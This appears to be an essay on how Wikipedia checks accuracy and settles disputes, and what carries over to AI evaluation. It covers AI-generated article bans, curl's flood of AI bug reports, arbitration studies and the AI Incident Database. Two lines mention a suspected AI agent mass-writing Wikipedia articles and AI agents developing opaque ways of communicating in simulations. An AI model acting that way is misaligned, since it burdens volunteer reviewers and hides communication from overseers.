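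The best-known comparison of Wikipedia's accuracy with that of a traditional encyclopedia appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2005. Experts reviewed pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without knowing which was which. Across 42 pairs, they found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica objected, among other things, that reviewers had seen edited or partial versions of its articles, but *Nature* stood by the study.

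Wikipedia did worse on history in 2008, when the librarian Lucy Holman Rector compared nine of its articles with other reference works. Rector put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80% and that of the other works at 95% or 96%. A 2012 pilot study for the Wikimedia Foundation was more favourable to Wikipedia, but it covered only 22 articles in three languages.

These samples are small and old, and researchers mostly chose subjects that conventional encyclopedias also cover. The results make it reasonable to believe that open editing can come close to expert editing on well-known scientific topics, but they don't show how accurate Wikipedia is across the millions of articles that have no counterpart in Britannica, which also have the fewest people watching them.

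### When writing is cheap and checking is not

Wikipedia's system is built on the assumption that contributing takes some effort. Wikipedia's page on large language models calls this an informal social contract, under which editors put work into their contributions so that others need not clean up after them. Someone with a chatbot can now produce a polished article with a dozen citations in a minute, while a volunteer may need an hour to open all twelve sources. Reverting still takes one click, but finding out whether to revert now takes most of the effort on the reviewer's side of the inequality above.

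AI also removes clues that patrollers relied on. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer and a longtime editor, says that editors used to judge contributors by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Current models write coherently about anything and often get the facts right, but Ross finds that matching a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down." Volunteers can see this kind of error only by reading the source. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an AI-written passage about a beetle species that cited real German and French works, but both were off topic and the French one was about a different organism.

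In August 2025, Wikipedia's community let administrators delete some AI-written articles without the usual seven-day discussion. Editors needed to delete bogus content as quickly as others could generate it, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that an article had to show obvious signs that nobody had checked the text, such as a leftover "Here is your article about". Articles with plainly false citations also qualified.

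Under a guideline of 24 November 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025), editors were not to generate new articles from scratch with AI, but the guideline did not rule out using AI to expand existing ones. On 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The exceptions are basic copyediting of one's own writing and translation of whole articles (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Earlier in March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Lebleu, who proposed the ban, warned that an agent can work "24 hours per day" and so cause more disruption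 than any human.

A ban on AI text doesn't help anyone recognise it. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. At that accuracy, many accusations would be false when AI text is uncommon. If 10 articles in 100 are AI-written, such a reader would correctly tag nine of them and wrongly tag nine of the other 90, so half the accusations would be false. Detection software has improved and may do better. Wiki Education ran one detector over years of old student work and got no hits from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But as 林 notes, a high detector score alone is not grounds for speedy deletion on English Wikipedia.

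Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content shifts the work of checking to whoever wants to keep the text. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, others may revert a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. The edits must match the known AI edits in timing and pattern, and the reverter must link to the discussion that justified the removal. Anyone may restore the material, but must first check it and its sources closely. Some good paragraphs will disappear because nobody cares enough to verify them. This loss seems acceptable if editors are careful about the initial finding against a contributor, because volunteers would otherwise spend hours on text that took a minute to produce.

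### The flood of bug reports

Open-source software projects had the same problem earlier and more severely, because some of them paid for submissions. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on an enormous number of devices. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real security holes. During 2025 the team received more and more reports that were long, confidently worded and wrong.

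According to LWN, a news site for the Linux community, Stenberg tried a form that asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project abolished the bounty at the end of January 2026.

curl also moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for hosting code, and then moved back to its old platform, HackerOne, within weeks. One of the reasons that Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, gave was that GitHub had no way to publish invalid reports. The team wanted every report to start private and become public once it had dealt with it, whether or not the report was correct. Stenberg also wanted to be able to limit how many reports a person could send and to require accounts of a certain age,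 and expected to need some record of how reporters had behaved in the past.

The results surprised the team. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), junk was no longer a problem by April, yet reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The share that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, at or above the 2024 level. Removing the money may have driven away the people who sent junk, but AI tools were also getting better at finding bugs in those months, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

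The reports improved without reducing the team's work. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said that reports averaged more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. At 30 reports a month and the April confirmation rate, the team would have four or five real vulnerabilities to fix and about 25 detailed reports to study and reject. In early June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, counted thirteen vulnerabilities to be announced with the next release, the most the project had ever had for one release. curl then announced that it would accept no security reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload*.

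Rules against bad submissions would not have prevented that closure. The reports were worth having, and there were too few people to read them.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Wikipedia's layers of error checking work best when any reader can see an error, anyone can easily undo it, and everyone can see who did what. AI evaluation meets these conditions unevenly.

Incident databases come closest to Wikipedia in making errors visible, because a reader who doubts an entry can open the news report it cites. A red teamer's finding is harder to check, because the reader needs the exact prompts and the model version, and the model may answer differently the next time. How easily people can spot mistakes in benchmark questions depends on the subject. Many people can spot a wrong sum, but spotting a wrong answer about drug doses may require a pharmacist, and a large crowd of non-pharmacists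 will not make up for the lack of one.

A database entry is easier to correct than a benchmark. Correcting one benchmark answer means scoring every model again, and by then people may have quoted the old ranking. Instructions that help someone build a weapon can't be withdrawn once they are public, so publishing them before review would be irresponsible. curl's preferred procedure suits such cases better because a report stays private while the team deals with it and becomes public afterwards, even if it was wrong. The delay protects users, and publication lets outsiders judge how well the team handled the report.

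Public history is the easiest of the three to copy. A project can record who submitted each report, who accepted or rejected it and why, and how many of the submitter's earlier reports proved correct. These records are most valuable when AI makes every submission look competent, because a track record takes longer to fake than a well-written report. But they put newcomers at a disadvantage, including a nurse who finds one serious flaw and never submits another report. A project should therefore use the records to decide which reports to read first, and still set aside time for newcomers.

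## How Wikipedia settles disputes

A revert settles the matter only if everybody agrees the edit was bad. When two editors each think the other is wrong, they can keep reverting each other indefinitely, which Wikipedia's editors call an edit war. To stop this, Wikipedia has a series of procedures that get slower and more formal, ending with an elected committee.

Wikipedia editors once disputed whether Charles Darwin's article should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were both born on 12 February 1809. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) reports that the dispute went through two polls, comments from outside editors, a request for mediation, and a formal arbitration case with more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors from the site for a month and barred one of them from articles about either man. They did not rule on whether the article should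 mention the shared birthday, and other editors could continue to debate it.

### From the talk page to the committee

Wikipedia generally forbids editors from reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Editors who disagree are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page instead, and refusing to discuss it in good faith can count against them later.

If two editors still can't agree, either can ask for a third opinion, which Wikipedia's third opinion page describes as voluntary, nonbinding advice from someone uninvolved. Disputes among more people can go to a noticeboard, where volunteer moderators help with fairly simple cases.

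For harder questions, an editor can open a request for comment. The editor writes a neutral question on the talk page, and a bot lists it publicly and notifies some of the people who have volunteered to take part. The discussion runs for 30 days by default. An editor who took no part in it may then close it by summing up the arguments and stating the outcome.

The last step is the Arbitration Committee, which has fifteen members elected by the editors. It handles serious misconduct that the community has failed to stop, and its decisions are binding.

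### Consensus and the rule on sources

Wikipedia's editors say they decide by consensus, which doesn't require everyone to agree. Under Wikipedia's policy on consensus, the quality of an argument matters more than how many editors support it, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. One reason not to count votes is that people can open extra accounts or recruit friends. The editor who sums up a request for comment, called the closer, is therefore supposed to weigh the arguments.

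Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, thinks Wikipedia's consensus process has gone badly wrong. In *End decision making by consensus*, he argues that some disagreements are intractable because some people refuse to let others have a fair say, and that Wikipedia has twisted "consensus" into its opposite. The word is an odd one for a decision that many participants may oppose. The process also gives closers a lot of discretion, since they decide which arguments were good.

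Sourcing rules limit that discretion. Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors add a claim only if a reliable source has published it, even if they are sure it is true. Suppose one editor is certain a politician took bribes and another is certain the politician is innocent. They will probably never agree about the bribes, but they can agree that two newspapers reported an investigation and that the politician denied the charge. Editors then have to settle whether reliable sources make a claim instead of whether it is true, and anyone with access to the sources can check what they reported.

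This narrows disputes, but editors still argue about which sources are reliable and how much space each view deserves. The rule couldn't settle the quarrel over Darwin's birthday, which was about whether the coincidence was worth mentioning. The rule also keeps out facts that nobody has published, such as Valentyn Nefedov's count of the garden societies in his village.

### Why a third of requests for comment go stale

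Jane Im led the main study of requests for comment, which her co-author Amy Zhang describes in detail in her doctoral thesis, *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (2019). Im and colleagues collected 7,316 requests made on English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017 and could work out what happened to 7,087 of them. Im released the collected requests for other researchers in *rfc.sql* (2018).

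| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor formally closed it | 4,086 | 57.65% |
| Somebody ended it informally, for example by withdrawing it | 672 | 9.48% |
| It went stale, with no activity until a bot removed it from the list | 2,329 | 32.86% |

Some accounts say that 58% of requests were formally closed, and others that a third were not closed. These figures don't add up to 100% because the remaining 42% includes requests that ended informally as well as the third that went stale. *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the university laboratory where Zhang worked, calls that third "unresolved". This is slightly too strong, because when the researchers read 40 requests without a formal closure, they found two that a bot had delisted although the participants seemed to agree. Those participants may have seen the answer and left.

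Of the 40 requests, 22 contained comments about how the discussion itself was going. In 14 of these, the problem was with the person who opened the request, who had, for example, asked a vague or slanted question. Another four had too much bickering, and in the remaining four the answer was obvious. The other 18 requests contained no explicit reason, and the researchers suspect that outsiders weren't interested.

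Ten frequent closers gave further reasons in interviews. Six said they might lack the expertise to close a request, and six said some discussions were too complicated to understand. The hardest ones took several hours. Closers can also make enemies. After one closer settled a fight between two large factions, people cited that decision as a reason to oppose the closer's later application for a role on Wikipedia.

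A small group of people closes many of the requests. Although 759 people closed at least one, 57% of them closed only one, and the busiest account closed 352, or nearly 9% of the total. Formally closed requests took 45.6 days on average, and more than a third of that time, 16.7 days, was spent waiting after the final comment for somebody to write up the result.

The researchers also trained a program to predict which requests would go stale. Given the whole discussion, it was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for guessing that every request would be closed. Its published error rates imply that, out of 100 requests, it would flag 26, of which 17 would go stale, and miss another 16 that would. After one week of discussion, its accuracy was above 70%. (MIT CSAIL gives 75% for the first week, but Zhang's thesis gives that figure for complete discussions.) A program like this might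 help editors decide where to send more experienced participants, whose presence was associated with a somewhat better chance of closure, but it wouldn't increase the number of people available to close requests.

### What the Arbitration Committee decides

Until late 2003, the worst quarrels went to Jimmy Wales. When he asked for ideas on a mailing list, a Brooklyn lawyer named Alex Roshuk replied within half an hour with a 1,300-word plan based on commercial arbitration. Another editor protested that Wikipedia's goal was "to make an encyclopedia, not a judicial system." Wales largely followed Roshuk's plan, and the new Arbitration Committee decided its first case in February 2004. Its planners had agreed early on that it would not hear disputes about whether an article was true.

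Hoffman and Mehra and their students coded 268 arbitration decisions from January 2005 to September 2007 and found no sign that the arbitrators were ruling on content. The arbitrators found antisocial conduct, such as harassment or racist attacks, in 65% of cases. They found edit warring and similar refusals to cooperate in 47%, breaches of editing policies in about 42%, and impersonation, mostly through sockpuppets (extra accounts used to pose as different people), in 28%.

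The penalties depended on the type of misconduct. Hoffman and Mehra estimated how likely a case was to end in a site-wide ban.

| What the arbitrators found | Estimated chance of a site ban |
|---|---|
| Breaches of editing policies only | 6% |
| The average mix of findings | 16% |
| Either antisocial conduct or impersonation | about 21% |
| Both antisocial conduct and impersonation | 38% |

Editors who broke the editing rules usually got a warning, probation or a ban from particular articles. Hoffman and Mehra conclude that the committee removes people who make the project unbearable and keeps those who might still be useful, without trying to end their arguments. This fits the figures well, but the same arbitrators wrote both the findings and the penalties, and they may have described an editor's behaviour more harshly once they had decided on a ban. The study also didn't measure whether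 the articles improved.

### Whether standing buys leniency

A committee that wants to keep useful editors has to judge who is useful, and this may favour those who are well connected. For *Canceling Disputes*, Grisel (2023) examined all 524 cases that the committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020 and interviewed 28 editors, including arbitrators and people they had sanctioned. Grisel estimated how well connected the losing parties were by counting their edits to pages about Wikipedia's rules and governance. Penalties ranged from admonishments to site bans, and parties with fewer of these edits tended to receive harsher ones.

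Well-connected editors may get lighter penalties because they behave better, as Grisel points out, but the interviews suggest that there are other reasons too. One arbitrator said that the committee gives "longtime contributors more leeway", and other interviewees talked about "unblockables" who were almost impossible to punish. Anybody can submit a statement before a case starts, so popular editors can show how much support they have. In one case about drug prices, at least thirty editors submitted statements. An editor who lost administrator rights said that the committee had simply "wanted the fight to be not happening", and that it was easier to restrict one person than a hundred.

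The arbitrator's admission about leeway deserves more weight because, unlike that editor, the arbitrator had no obvious grievance. But leeway for long service isn't necessarily corrupt. Steve Dunlop, an arbitrator, told Hoffman and Mehra that the test was whether people contributed enough "to overcome the trouble they cause." Grisel's measure can't separate hard work from good connections, because somebody with thousands of edits to policy pages is probably both hardworking and well connected.

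Standing also seems to affect who gets a hearing. In *Conflict and Control* (2024), Narayan, Smith and colleagues assembled 1,483 cases proposed between 2004 and 2023 and found that the committee was more likely to accept a case from someone of higher stature, measured by role, length of service and number of edits. Grisel counted only 524 decided cases, which suggests that the committee turns most proposals away. According to IASC's conference programme, *Understanding Governance Across Peer-Produced Knowledge Commons’ Lifecycles* (2025), Narayan later analysed 203 cases from 2008 to 2024 and found that editors of higher stature were more likely to get warnings, while less experienced ones tended to get bans. In Grisel's data, bans also fell mostly on people with less standing, but the people who received formal warnings had few policy edits. Neither study can show how much of this is favouritism,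 because neither compares people who did the same thing.

The Spanish Wikipedia set up a similar committee and then abolished it. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Sefidari and Ortega, 2014) covers all 89 cases the committee received in 2007 and 2008. Every committee member was an administrator, and an administrator was a party to 78% of the cases. The committee dismissed 62 of the 69 cases ordinary editors brought, but accepted 44% of those from administrators. The community suspended the committee at the end of 2008 and dissolved it after a vote in April 2009.

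Sefidari and Ortega blame the committee's lack of ordinary editors. This is plausible, but ordinary editors may also have brought weaker cases, and some members thought slowness was the problem. A high rejection rate alone probably doesn't end a committee, since the English one has survived while refusing most proposals. But a refusal must be harder to accept when everyone on the panel belongs to the group you are complaining about.

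### Groups with opposing politics

Opposing views can be useful if they don't disrupt the discussion. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied more than 200,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They placed each editor on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism or conservatism. Articles whose editors were spread more widely along the scale tended to be of higher quality.

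In the main result for political articles, a one-unit increase in polarization, defined as the variance of the editors' scores, multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 18.6. But scores ran from −1 to +1, so a one-unit increase would mean going from every editor having the same score to half the editors being at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the model used the variance without rescaling it, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and about 3% for articles on social issues and science.

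Talk page discussions suggest how editors who disagree might improve an article. Polarized groups argued longer about a narrower range of subjects, cited Wikipedia's policies more often, and had fewer toxic outbursts. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) likewise treats political disagreement among the Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

The evidence has serious limits. Editors chose which articles to work on, so subjects that attract both sides may also attract more careful work, although the researchers controlled for article length and the number of edits and editors. A program graded quality from features of the text, which is a poor way to detect false or biased claims. The political scores are also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party allegiance that 28 American editors reported. These statistics add only a little support for putting both critics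 and defenders of AI companies on a panel that judges AI systems, which seems reasonable mainly because each side will look for mistakes that the other would miss.

### Disputes about AI

The Arbitration Committee is a poor model for most disputes about AI evaluation because it doesn't decide whether content is correct, which an evaluator has to do. Wikipedia can leave a disagreement about content open for years, since an article can present two views and still be useful. A benchmark question needs one correct answer, and a developer needs to know whether a reported flaw is real before spending weeks on it. A similar committee could deal with testers who fabricate results or harass each other. Requests for comment are a better starting point for adjudication, which means deciding whether a report, entry or question is valid.

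The rule on sources would need a replacement, though. Incident databases can mostly keep it because they work from news reports, and benchmark writers can often cite a textbook. But a red teamer's discovery is new by definition, so Wikipedia's rule would exclude it. A record complete enough for others to rerun the test could replace the published source, if it also counts the failed attempts. People could then check whether a model gives a certain answer in at least three of ten attempts, and whether the developer's own policy forbids that answer, instead of arguing about whether the model is dangerous. People with opposite views on AI risk could agree on both. This stops working when no policy covers the behaviour, or when the developer withdraws the version that the tester used.

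In most Wikipedia disputes, everyone can read the same edit history, but in a dispute about AI, sometimes only one side has the evidence. If a tester reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and the developer replies that this almost never happens, only the developer has the logs. Volunteers can't make the company hand them over, but they can record the frequency as unknown and refuse to credit any claim that outsiders can't check. To be fair, they would have to treat testers who keep their prompts secret the same way, even when the secrecy is sensible.

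Favouritism should be easier to avoid than it is on Wikipedia, because the people ruling on a report usually don't need to know who sent it. A project could hide the name at that stage, even if it uses submitters' records to decide which reports to read first. This would not work in a small field where everyone recognises each other's methods.

Slowness is a bigger problem, because a request for comment that takes 45 days may end after the developer has replaced the model. Grisel notes that disputes typically last for months or years before they reach the Arbitration Committee. Wikipedia handles urgent cases by acting before the dispute is settled. Administrators can block an account or protect a page at once, and arbitrators can impose temporary measures while they hear a case. An AI project could similarly have two or three people on a rota give a provisional ruling within a few days, publish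 their reasons, and let a slower public discussion overturn the ruling. A rota would also make someone responsible for closing cases, so fewer should be left unresolved. But the people on it would have to work when a case arrived, whether or not it interested them, and volunteers are used to choosing their own tasks.

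## Documenting AI incidents

Documenting incidents is more like writing an encyclopedia than the other two AI jobs are, because most of the evidence is already public. The AI Incident Database works from news stories, court filings and official notices, much as Wikipedia's editors work from published sources. Its editors have to find the documents, work out which ones describe the same event, and summarise it fairly, but they don't need access to the model or a company's permission.

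The database started in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its founder, the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor, wanted AI to have a shared record of failures, like the one that has helped make flying safe. McGregor argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that without such a record, companies keep repeating each other's mistakes.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that implicates an AI system. "Alleged" means that the editors record what sources report without investigating it themselves. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. An event counts as near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that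 is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database has a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet led to an event, such as an unexploited security weakness.

### From news story to numbered incident

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. Anyone who read an article about the motion could submit it to the database, using a form with fields for the article's web address, title, author, dates and full text.

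An editor then searches the database for the firm, the case name and distinctive phrases from the article. If the event already has an entry, the editor attaches the article to it as another report, the database's term for a source document. One incident can have dozens of reports. If not, the editor decides whether the event qualifies as an incident. The source must describe a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. These false citations qualify because they reached a court and burdened the legal process, but they wouldn't have if a lawyer had caught them in a private draft.

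The motion became Incident 1558. Editors dated it 9 April, the day the firm filed the motion, because they use the date of the event itself if they can establish it. They also write a neutral title and a description of about 500 characters, and tag who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess the developer, for instance from a law firm's list of clients. If a court later punishes the lawyers, editors add that news to the same entry. A separate event in which the same system does similar harm for similar reasons may count as a "variant" of the first. People or software then classify some entries by type of harm or cause.

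Unlike Wikipedia, the database publishes an entry only after an editor approves it. This review is sensible for entries that link named people and companies to serious harm, but it means the database can grow only as fast as its editors can review entries.

### Who does the work, and who pays

The AI Incident Database has very few editors. Its staff page lists two people who handle submissions, Atherton and McGregor, and in a May 2026 presentation, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) credited Atherton alone as the editing team. The staff page also credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, about half of the collection, if not more. Anonymous submitters together contributed 156.

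Atherton joined as a volunteer in June 2022 and is now lead editor at the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs the database. The staff page does not state whether the job is paid. Cause IQ, a directory of charities, lists no full-time employees for the Collaborative. Some people may still be paid, because the tax filing that Granted AI reproduces shows that another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports all the Collaborative's expenses. Several of the software engineers come from a research institute that supports the project and are presumably on salary. Most people who send in articles are volunteers, although one of the larger contributors was a contractor for the Partnership on AI, which helped set up the database.

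The database is partly a volunteer project, with a tiny core. If Atherton stopped, it would probably grow much more slowly, whereas Wikipedia could lose any one of its very active editors without much trouble. Atherton's interests also have a large influence on what the database contains.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is also short of money. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that visitors transferred enough data in November 2025 to download the complete database nearly 80,000 times, and that hosting costs jumped in December. McGregor doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell advice and software for managing risk and complying with regulations. Sponsors get early access to data, a chance to associate their brand with the database, and "direct input" into its development.

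Sponsors of this kind are better for independence than AI developers would be, but they still have interests. They sell more when businesses are worried about AI, and some of their customers may appear in the entries. The Collaborative can safely let sponsors suggest a better search tool, but it should keep them out of editorial decisions, such as what counts as an incident, and make their requests public.

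### One scandal or thousands of incidents?

The editors' procedure works well for a motion filed on a known day. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of cases that cause trouble: those with unclear dates, those that recur in nearly identical form, those whose harm is spread across society, and those missing important facts. All five researchers have worked on the database, so they know these difficulties firsthand but are not independent judges of how well it handles them.

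The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (Incident 101) raises all four problems. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations caused severe financial hardship, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

The incident has no obvious start or end. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm entered the decision process, and children placed in foster care continue to live with the consequences after the accusations stop. Under the current guide, editors date such a case by its earliest documented harm. This gives every entry a date, but a chart of incidents by year will show the whole scandal as a single event in one year.

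The database could also treat each family's case as a separate incident, with its own date and losses. Separate entries would show how large the scandal was, but they would overwhelm the collection, and editors could write them only for families whose cases had become public. The database keeps a single entry, so the scandal counts once, the same as Incident 1567, in which a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago.

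Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to the people who most doubted the result. The recommendations may have made politics worse, but unlike in the Dutch case, nobody can identify a particular person they harmed. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. Under the newer guide, editors should treat studies of a general pattern as issues unless the studies identify specific events, so a similar case might not become an incident today.

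The last problem is missing information. Journalists rarely have access to an algorithm's design or settings. Even with access to both, an editor could not be sure whether officials would have accused the same families without the algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that a legal duty to report incidents would not remove this uncertainty, because some logs record too little and others are lost or destroyed. They recommend marking which details are known and which are only possible.

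### Why the counts are not rates of harm

According to Atherton, the database added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 from February to April. It added 148 from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The database had more than 5,000 reports in January and 6,173 by mid-May.

According to the dates in Atherton's list, fewer than 60 of the 148 incidents happened between May and July. The others were older events that the editors had only just recorded, including a 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey. The 37% increase from 108 to 148 therefore doesn't mean that harm rose by 37%.

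Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. After coming across reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, Atherton searched the local press and found earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Without these entries, the increase would have been 23%. In the previous quarter, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans. These searches improve the collection by preserving cases that English-speaking readers would never have seen, but they also make it useless for comparing Kosovo with a country that nobody has searched.

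The expected number of entries, *N*, depends on four things:

*N = E × h × p × s*

Here *E* is how much people use a type of AI system, *h* is the number of harmful events per unit of use, *p* is the share of those events that somebody reports publicly, and *s* is the share of public reports that lead editors to create an entry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that raw counts do not separate use, harm and willingness to report. The Kosovo search shows that the counts also depend on *s*.

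Suppose robotaxis drive three times as far as they did last year and cause half as much harm per mile. Total harm rises by 50%, although each mile is safer. The number of entries also rises by 50% if journalists and editors behave as before, but it falls to 25% below last year's if journalists lose interest and cover half as large a share of the events.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss more of the harm that happens inside private organisations or in routine administration. A country without entries may therefore still have many incidents. The database is much better at showing that a type of failure has happened, and how, than at showing how often it happens. A hospital that wants to buy an AI alert system can learn from a single well-documented case without knowing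 how common such failures are.

### Why other collections have different totals

The volunteer-run AIAAIC repository is similar but has a wider scope. Its name stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so it can include controversies without a harmful event and automation that doesn't involve AI. Paeth and colleagues note that it also uses different methods, so its total would differ even if both teams used the same news reports.

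The OECD's largely automated monitor had more than 17,000 entries in September 2026, around ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Software groups articles from Event Registry, a commercial news collection, into events and writes an explanation of why each event counts as an incident. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that the monitor was adding about 330 entries a month when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total. The AI Incident Database added about 49 a month from May to July 2026, which was a busy quarter for it.

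The OECD's total is larger partly because its software can scan far more news than Atherton can read. But the total also includes hazards, which are dangers that have not yet caused harm, and several recent entries would probably not count as incidents under Atherton and McGregor's guide.

| Entry in the OECD's monitor | Likely treatment in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| China's minister of state security warns of AI-driven threats | Not an incident, because a general warning describes no event |
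| AI agents develop opaque ways of communicating in simulated environments | An issue, because nothing happened outside a test |
| A face search service leaves more than nine million images exposed online | Probably out of scope, because an ordinary security mistake exposed them |

The AI Incident Database is not always consistent about these distinctions either. A few months earlier, it had assigned an incident number to a cloud storage leak that looks much like the third case. The leak exposed nearly two million images from an AI platform called Secret Desires.

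Dividing one total by the other therefore does not show what share of incidents the volunteers missed. The automated monitor would be more useful as a source of leads that incident editors could check by hand, the way Wikipedia's patrollers check the edits that their broad filter flags.

### What machine classification adds

Incidents are hard to analyse until somebody has classified them. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, the database had about 750 incidents and two main classification schemes. People had classified 214 incidents (29%) under a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which describes the harm, and 188 (25%) under another, which covers technical causes. Careful classification is slow. Two people classify each incident independently under the CSET scheme, and others review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's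 *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify incidents. The model summarises all the reports on an incident, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk. In a separate step, it rates the severity of ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. For this it is given only the list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to mistakes. It also records a reason for each decision so that people can trace errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give.

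This tool is the basis of the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first test against experts. Two reviewers classified ten incidents under five schemes, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one set of answers. MIT compared the answers of eight models with this set. For schemes with ordered levels, it used a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this score, a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

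The two reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Several models scored at least as high on severity, but four of the eight models agreed with the experts on the AI Act's levels less than chance would predict. After MIT added five clarifications to the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five schemes.

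This result is weaker than it sounds because MIT wrote the clarifications after studying the models' mistakes on the same ten incidents, so the answers to the final test had already shaped the models' instructions. With only ten incidents, one changed answer moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. The comparison probably also favours the models, because MIT measured the reviewers against each other but measured the models against the answers the reviewers had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer individual mistakes. MIT plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for testing.

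Machine classification can cover the whole collection, which volunteers have not managed to do. MIT's tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as happening before a system's release. A researcher can use labels like these to find every case of a certain type and then read the reports. Before a researcher publishes a trend in severity, someone should check a random sample by hand. No classifier can correct for incidents that never reached the press.

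### Why companies and governments hold back

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would also collect incidents and share them with the database. After eight years, this has mostly not happened.

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to document incidents to legal liability. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show that it did harm, and an incident record is a written account of harm. Courts can order a company to hand over these records, so its engineers' candid explanation of a failure may become the plaintiff's best evidence. The risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid describing them as harm.

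This explanation is convincing, though it rests on McGregor's experience rather than on a study, and liability is unlikely to be the only reason. A company that publishes its failures also bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors learn from them. Promises of confidentiality might help with both problems. Anti-Corruption Report describes a site run by the nonprofit MITRE where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems and malicious uses of them.

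McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but incidents known only inside companies would stay out of the public record.

Governments have collected reports of computer security flaws for decades, and companies generally accept this because it helps them protect their products. Collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable is much more politically contentious. McGregor therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and expand later. This may be the most realistic way to begin, but a security register would leave out the Dutch scandal, which involved no attack. Governments that start with security incidents should set a date for including other kinds of harm, or they may never include them.

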